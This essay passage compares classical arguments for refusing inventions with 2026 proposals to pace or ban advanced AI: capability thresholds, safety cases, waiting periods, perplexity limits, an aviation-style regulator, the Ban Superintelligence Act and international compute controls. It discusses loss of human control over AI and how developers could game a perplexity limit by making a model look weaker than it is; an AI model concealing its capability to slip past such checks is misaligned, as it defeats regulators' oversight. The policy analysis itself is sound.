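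Delay can also go on too long. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that each extra year of safety research will eventually reduce the risk by less than the year before, until the reduction is smaller than the danger from some other technology that could arrive during that year. Delaying superintelligence by a year might therefore be worthwhile, while delaying it by several centuries might be a mistake.

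It is less clear how early the protection has to come. In modeling how a dangerous technology is repaired, Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that harms become harder to mitigate as the technology spreads. Sandbrink and colleagues think the strategy can still be useful late in the spread of some harmful technologies. Ozone-destroying refrigerants support their view, since manufacturers had sold them for about half a century before governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out. But that damage built up slowly and people could measure it, while a black ball from Bostrom's urn would leave far less time to respond.

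### Compared with classical supervision

The classics, as Strauss read them, cared whether inventions made citizens better or worse. Differential development aims to reduce risk, so it applies readily to the residue in the dyer's vats but hardly at all to young people competing in blue cloth. The definition could be extended to cover that competition, because Sandbrink and colleagues count slow and insidious harm to society as a risk. In practice, the extension would be limited. Sandberg doubts that technical fixes work where people disagree about what counts as an improvement, and people disagree about character more than almost anything else.

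Buterin is closer to the classics because he judges technologies partly by who will hold power once they spread. But he reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Strauss's city trusts the wise to decide what is good, whereas Buterin wants technologies that prevent any elite from deciding this for everyone else.

Thamus took the arts one at a time and praised or blamed each for its own effects, while someone who practises differential development considers a whole set of technologies together. They can refuse the blue dye in year 5 and welcome the same dye in year 12 because the antidote has arrived. Refusal is easier for an inventor to accept when the answer is "not yet" and comes with an explanation of what would change it. But the judge needs much more foresight, because they have to predict at least two technologies and how they will affect each other.

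A ministry, a foundation or a company can each slightly influence the order in which technologies arrive without anybody's permission, so differential development doesn't require a good and wise city to make the decisions. This removes much of the danger that a tyrant will take over the office that decides, because no such office is needed. But it also means that nobody is responsible for the order as a whole. For example, ten foundations could pay for antidotes and none for better vats without anyone breaking a rule.

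Strauss and Bostrom are closer on permanent restrictions than they first appear. Strauss's city would presumably suppress a harmful invention for as long as it stayed harmful. Bostrom could not accept a general refusal of this kind, because he counts a permanent halt to technological progress as an existential disaster, and he intends his delays to end when the defence is ready. But he also wanted to put off biological weapons for as long as possible, without naming a point at which he would welcome them. If the defence never arrives, a delay becomes a ban, and its supporters have to justify a permanent restriction.

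Differential development ought to improve on the older idea most in war, because it distinguishes between military inventions, while Strauss's exception covers them in general. A city could build walls and antidotes while holding back siege engines and poisons. Yet Buterin expects any government that passes a safety law to exempt its own military, although he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. Bostrom also made an exception. He considered inventions that help attack and defence equally to be neutral, but welcomed them from countries "we identify as responsible" because they widen the lead over possible enemies. As a last resort, he would even accept force against a state that pressed ahead with a sufficiently dangerous technology without adequate controls. He did not say who "we" are, and it is hard to think of a government that would not consider its own country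 responsible.

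## Licences, capability limits and bans for advanced AI

A community that refuses a technology until a defence is ready needs a way to tell when the defence is ready. Many proposals for advanced AI base the decision on what a system can do. Evaluators test the system for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could cause or enable large-scale harm, such as guiding a beginner through making a biological weapon. If those capabilities cross a threshold, the developer must add safeguards or stop. The proposals of 2026 differ mainly in who would set the threshold and who could enforce it.

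### How a capability threshold works

OpenAI sets its own capability thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. Under the 2025 version, a model with "High" capability in a field such as cybersecurity needs safeguards before release, while one with "Critical" capability needs them during development. The Critical threshold for cybersecurity is roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might meet this threshold.

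Testing for capabilities avoids part of the problem of foresight. Plato's Thamus had to predict what writing would do to the Egyptians, whereas an examiner only has to find out whether a model can break into a computer. But a model can fail the test and still be dangerous. If it succeeds at an attack once in every 100 tries on average, it has about an 82 per cent chance of failing all 20 attempts in a test, and the examiner will then probably call it harmless. Criminals who make 1,000 attempts can expect about ten successes. Developers therefore need to set the threshold some way below the level of capability they fear.

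The test also comes late if a model is dangerous even inside the company that made it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, therefore proposed requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those engineers write for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI conceded that nobody can yet make one as rigorous for AI. A safety case would still reverse the modern presumption that Winner described, because the developer would have to give reasons for going ahead.

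### Companies that want to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that AI might soon automate AI research and then improve faster than people could understand or control it. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

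Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), sketched a law based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier in general. He still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because of AI's benefits and partly because of the danger of letting authoritarian states build it first.

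The speed limit is the most specific of the five. AI companies already use their models to write code and filter data for the next model. If this went far enough, each model would build the next, with no human involved or able to follow the work. Amodei thinks this would be dangerous for any company to do, but there is no obvious point where ordinary use of AI turns into it. He therefore suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly better model to improve future ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

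Anthropic also took two steps on its own. To improve security and alignment, it delayed its next model's pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. As an experiment, it promised a 14-day waiting period for each new frontier model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the pretraining delay "very substantial", because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

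The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model of AI progress to estimate the delay's effect. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because the company's other research continues. Amodei and Lifland can both be right, since six weeks may be a real sacrifice for a company in a close race and still give everyone else almost no extra time.

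The waiting period has a larger effect because it applies again to each new AI model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same forecasting model to estimate when AI far beyond human ability would arrive.

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
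|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

These figures are medians or single results from a model with wide uncertainty, and they don't confirm one another because they all rest on the same project's assumptions. They fall well short of what Amodei wanted, since, as Gould and Bostock point out, he wrote in September of gaining an extra year or two. Researchers lose little while they wait, because they keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher, comparing the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and the 14-day promise to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

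Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies may spend on AI research. He also disagrees with Amodei about how long it would take to make AI safe. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development. A few careful companies and a domestic law might be enough if Amodei is right, but if Lifland is right, slowing down under these measures would use up America's lead over China long before the safety work was finished.

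### OpenAI's limit and the dispute over perplexity

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, published *People must remain in control of the future*. Their proposal goes further in one respect, by calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". Passing each limit would require evidence of adequate safeguards. In a passage quoted in Faisal's (2026) *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, they say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. They also argue that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable.

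Downes (2026), in the short commentary on the post *People must remain in control of the future*, thinks this is a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is a fair criticism of limits that can move and have no numerical value. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already proposed a measure that could provide one.

Pachocki, quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, wants AI developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measures, and not to cross it until they reach a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of a text. If a model gives the pieces that actually occur the probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its average loss is −(1/n) Σ log pᵢ, and its perplexity is the exponential of that loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is about as uncertain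 as someone predicting a fair coin toss. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, which with natural logarithms is a perplexity of about 2, but he does not say that the first limit should be there.

Perplexity is attractive as a measure because developers already track it and because it has kept falling as models improve, while many other tests have become too easy. Using it is an attempt to find a scale for the kind of technology speed limit that Koh and Sanguanmoo studied. But the scale differs between companies. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic cuts each word into more of them than OpenAI does. Suppose two equally good models have the same total loss of 140 on a passage, but one reads it as 200 tokens and the other as 250. Their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.56, so if the limit were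 0.70, the second model would appear to be far past it when the first had only just reached it. Dividing by the number of letters instead of tokens would fix this, as long as everyone used the same passage.

Perplexity also misses capabilities gained after pretraining, and these are harder to correct for. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Their pretraining loss was roughly the same, so a regulator who watched only perplexity would have seen hardly any change.

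Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's own figures in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, and notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic expects a cap on pretraining to encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the time to find better ways of training models.

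Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could game a perplexity limit. For example, someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly wherever a Z occurred, and so look weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of pacing AI development, and harder to game than a requirement to write a convincing safety case, since it at least involves a number.

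### A regulator modelled on aviation

Both companies would be judging their own inventions until somebody else had the power to stop them. Amodei had proposed giving the government that power in June. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares advanced AI to aeroplanes and medicines, which are valuable but can kill many people if somebody designs them badly, and wants a regulator like the US Federal Aviation Administration. His scheme has these main parts:

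- A qualified outside body must test every model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power.
- It tests for four risks, namely cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government may block or deter the deployment of a model that presents an unacceptable risk.
- Developers must keep strong security around their models and promptly report serious incidents.

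The testers could be civil servants or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The computing-power threshold exempts small developers, but it also exempts any dangerous model trained with less computing power than the threshold.

Amodei openly acknowledges the problem of foresight, citing both Hayek's argument about what regulators cannot know and the Collingridge dilemma. He says nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 how the dangers would appear, so a detailed law could easily have missed them. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and incidents, including laws in California, New York and Illinois. He thinks the dangers are now plain enough for binding rules. This is a reasonable answer to Collingridge if harm grows gradually and disclosure reveals it in time, but it would not have helped with a black ball from Bostrom's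 urn, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

The comparison with aviation is also imperfect. An aeroplane changes little after it passes inspection, and if it crashes, inspectors can ground others of the same type. But people can modify an AI model after its release, and if they can download it, nobody can recall the copies. Amodei himself expects that the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than aeroplanes, in which case he would want stricter rules.

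He limited the grounds for refusing a model to the four risks, and asked for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Under such a law, a president could not lawfully block a model because it criticised him. By November, Amodei wanted the power of refusal to cover training and use inside a company as well as commercial release. Lifland expects bitter disputes over such decisions because nobody can yet measure the risks well, but he prefers those disputes to trusting the companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

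In the second essay, Amodei also opposed using federal law to block stricter state laws, and said that companies that comply with regulations should still be liable for harm caused by their negligence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points but considers Anthropic's standard of safety woefully inadequate. He adds that by trying to lead the industry towards better practice, Anthropic also leads it faster towards superintelligence.

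American federal policy has been much looser than any of this. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that breaks a voluntary promise risks embarrassment, which may not deter it when a rival is about to overtake it.

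### The Ban Superintelligence Act

The companies propose to pace the development of superintelligence, but Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want Congress to ban it. Their Ban Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 in the House) dates from September 2026 and has not become law. If it does not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and supporters would have to introduce it again.

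The libertarian magazine *Reason* objected that the bill would cover AI that people already use. Any ban on superintelligence is open to this kind of objection, because the word has no natural boundary. A legislator could define it as AI that surpasses people in at least one intellectual task, but that would ban chess programs and pocket calculators. If the definition required AI to surpass people in every such task, a system that fell short in just one would still be legal, so the ban would apply to nothing until very late. A definition in between has to specify how many tasks count and which people the AI is compared with. AI is, in Amodei's words, "surpassing human capabilities in domain after domain", so a threshold that seemed distant when the law was drafted might cover ordinary products by the time it came into force.

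Legislators can avoid some of this by banning inputs, such as training runs above a certain size, which inspectors can measure much more easily than intelligence. But researchers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computing power, so the size limit has to keep falling, and the ban then covers more and more harmless systems.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan published in 2024 by Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and several colleagues, proposes that states forbid superintelligence for at least 20 years. States would also forbid some of the steps towards it, such as AI that improves other AI at machine speed, and would license powerful systems that fall short of the ban. Its central reason for the ban is that nobody knows how to control an AI much more capable than its makers. If so, an office asked to license such an AI would have no safeguard to require, and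 could only refuse every application or approve some without good grounds.

That is a strong argument against licensing superintelligence now, but a weaker one against licensing the next model, which will probably be only somewhat better than the last. However, nobody knows how many such steps are left before superintelligence, and each one may look safe because the one before it was. Banning the intermediate models as well would partly solve this problem, but it would make the ban much wider and bring back the worry about ordinary AI raised in *Reason*.

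If the legislature will lift a ban once developers show they can control the system, the ban works like a licensing requirement that no developer yet meets. The main practical difference between a ban and Amodei's scheme is that, if officials do nothing, a ban stops the system from being developed or sold, while Amodei's scheme lets it go ahead.

### An agreement between states

An American ban would leave Chinese developers free to continue, and the two countries would be in much the same position as the two cities choosing whether to build a siege engine. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as it can, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would want the United States to resume research as slowly as it could without falling behind.

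In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether states will still be able to make such an agreement by the time they want one. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt. His analysis is also useful to readers who favour less than a halt, because he argues that slowing or steering AI requires largely the same mechanisms as stopping it.

The regime he considers would limit the computing power for any single training run. States would move all but the smallest collections of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that weakens the limit, and check one another's compliance. People could go on using existing AI. The scheme concentrates on training because it is hard to hide. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but anyone with a copy can run it on a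 few.

This makes the moment of invention matter much more than it did for the dye. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if, with or without modification, it could cause catastrophic harm directly or substantially help to develop another model that could. Once a company has trained one, deleting it does not solve the problem. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive, and no government could prove to its rivals that it had kept no copy. States would have to watch every cluster of chips able to run the model, and there may be too many to watch.

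A limit on computing power also becomes less effective over time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At those rates, a dangerous model that needs 100,000 chips today would need between about 1,700 and 33,000 a year from now, assuming the training run takes the same length of time.

| Chips that would be enough | If the need falls 3-fold a year | If it falls 60-fold a year |
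|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | After 4.2 years | After 1.1 years |
| 10 | After 8.4 years | After 2.2 years |
| 1 | After 10.5 years | After 2.8 years |

At the slower rate, governments would have most of a decade before they had to search for something the size of a cupboard, but at the faster rate they would have to do so before they could finish negotiating. Barnett therefore thinks that any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably have to cover some research as well as chips. He suggests tracking the fairly small number of researchers who can advance the field and interviewing them regularly. This is intrusive and open to the same objections about liberty as the surveillance Bostrom discusses, though it would affect far fewer people. It would also fail if AI could do the research instead.

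Barnett describes fifteen ways in which states could lose the option of restraint, and judges how hard each would be to undo.

| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Possible | Tampering with the monitoring of chips; growing political influence of AI companies; refusal to allow inspections; weak enforcement |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing or new chips; training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research; public dependence on AI; changes in international politics |
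| Almost impossible | Better training methods; new kinds of AI; the development or release of a dangerous model; the release of AI that acts on its own |

On this account, the political obstacles are mostly easier to remove than the technical ones. A government that refuses inspectors can admit them later, but it cannot make engineers forget a method. Barnett therefore recommends acting early and cautiously, because people may not recognise the point of no return. Restraint itself creates some of the danger, since a state that expects a global ban has a reason to stockpile chips beforehand and hide them. Military data centres would be hard to inspect even if their owners had nothing to hide.

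Frontier AI looks most like nuclear weapons when judged by the conditions that Sandberg drew from past bans. It needs large facilities, and a few firms make nearly all the advanced chips, so there is something to control, but demand is enormous. Controls on nuclear weapons have held moderately well under similar conditions. The same degree of success would be worth less with AI, because a model can be copied onto a drive without the additional scarce material that each new bomb requires.

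### Compared with the classical city

Strauss's city and the regulators Amodei and Barnett want would all decide about an invention before people adopt it, and could refuse it even if people wanted to buy it. They also face the problem that rivals may develop what they refuse. When Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, he accepts a version of Strauss's remark that the bad impose their law on the good.

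They differ most clearly in their grounds. Three of Amodei's four risks are ways of causing a catastrophe, and he includes the fourth because it could make the others worse. None of the four would be grounds for a regulator to refuse a chatbot because it makes people idle. Amodei does write that finding meaning and purpose after AI takes over much of people's work matters more than replacing their income, but he thinks society as a whole has to work this out and that policy cannot do it directly. The classical thinkers, as Strauss presents them, would have considered this the first task of politics.

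OpenAI's limit fits the contrast less neatly. Even a perfectly benevolent superintelligence that killed nobody would cross it if people could no longer understand or direct it. The limit therefore guards against losing self-government, which Ober and Tasioulas count as part of living well. Strauss also feared that humanity would become subject to its own inventions. Yet OpenAI wants to preserve people's control over their future without saying what they should do with it, which a classical lawgiver would also have wanted to settle.

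The classical city would have examined inventions one at a time, such as a dye, a loom or a siege engine. An AI that can do research is a source of further inventions, so a limit on it affects medicines and weapons that nobody has yet imagined. Amodei tries to treat AI and its inventions separately. In the June essay he wants tighter control of AI but quicker approval of the drugs it helps to discover, for example by letting regulators accept computer simulations in place of some slower tests. Strauss thought modern science had made it necessary to supervise inquiry as well as its products, and Barnett's limits on research come closer to that.

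### Europe's prohibited practices

The European Union already bans some uses of AI outright, and few of them have much to do with catastrophe. Article 5 of its AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025, with fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As adopted in 2024, it prohibits eight practices:

- manipulating people by subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm
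- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause such harm
- scoring people by their social behaviour or personality, where this leads to unjustified or unrelated bad treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime purely from a profile or personality traits
- building databases of faces by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
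- sorting people by biometric data to infer such things as their race, religion or sexual orientation
- identifying people from a distance in public places in real time for law enforcement, with some exceptions

Most of these bans concern power. A school that reads its pupils' emotions, or a police force that can identify everyone in a crowd, gains power over people even if nobody is injured. Winner emphasised this reason for refusing inventions, and legislators are willing to act on it. The contrast between ancient worries about character and modern worries about catastrophe is therefore too simple.

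The first two prohibitions come closer to a concern with character. They protect people's ability to make their own decisions, which a classical city would also have valued, but they don't regulate what people decide. A company may use AI to sell blue cloth to vain young people as long as it doesn't trick them or exploit a weakness in a way likely to cause serious harm. An Aristotelian would say that the vanity itself is the harm, but the Act doesn't recognise this kind of harm.

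These rules also restrict practices rather than capabilities. Software that may not be used to detect boredom in a worker's face may still be used to detect drowsiness in a driver's. A rule of this kind preserves most of the benefits, but it relies on inspectors finding out how people use a system once they have it, so it would be a poor defence against a model that could help one person start a plague.

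The Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exception is much the same as the one Strauss's classics made, but it is wider, because national security covers much of what a government might do to its own people.

### Companion chatbots for children

Restrictions on companion chatbots come closest to the classical concern. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers AI chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users that they are talking to AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express thoughts of suicide. For users they know are children, operators must also make the chatbot remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to keep it from producing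 sexual images or encouraging sexual conduct.

A state can justify preventing suicide without a theory of virtue. The reminder to take a break must reflect a worry about habits, because three hours of harmless conversation injures nobody. Plato's Athenian, who thought that children's games shape the adults they become, would have recognised this worry. Liberals can accept such rules more easily for children than for adults, since a child has not yet formed the judgement that the state is supposed to respect, and California requires much less on behalf of adults.

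In October 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 but on the same day vetoed a stricter bill, which would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-injury. He feared that the bill would amount to a complete ban on children's use of conversational AI. The same month, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would forbid companies to offer AI companions to minors anywhere in the United States.

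In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed broader rules for humanlike AI. The draft would have required a guardian's consent before a child could use a chatbot for emotional companionship, and a reminder to users of any age after two hours of use. It would also have forbidden companies to design such services with the goal of replacing social contact. That ban reflects a judgement about how adults ought to live, and a village that regretted losing its daily meeting at the well might have made the same judgement. The draft also required the services to uphold "core socialist values", which shows how easily a government that supervises character can use that power to protect its own doctrine.

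Even a legislature that agrees about children has trouble defining what it is restricting. The model behind a companion chatbot may also help with homework, and a lonely child can ask a homework helper to be a friend. A ban on companion chatbots therefore mostly controls which uses companies design for and advertise, unless it also covers general-purpose systems, the outcome Newsom feared.
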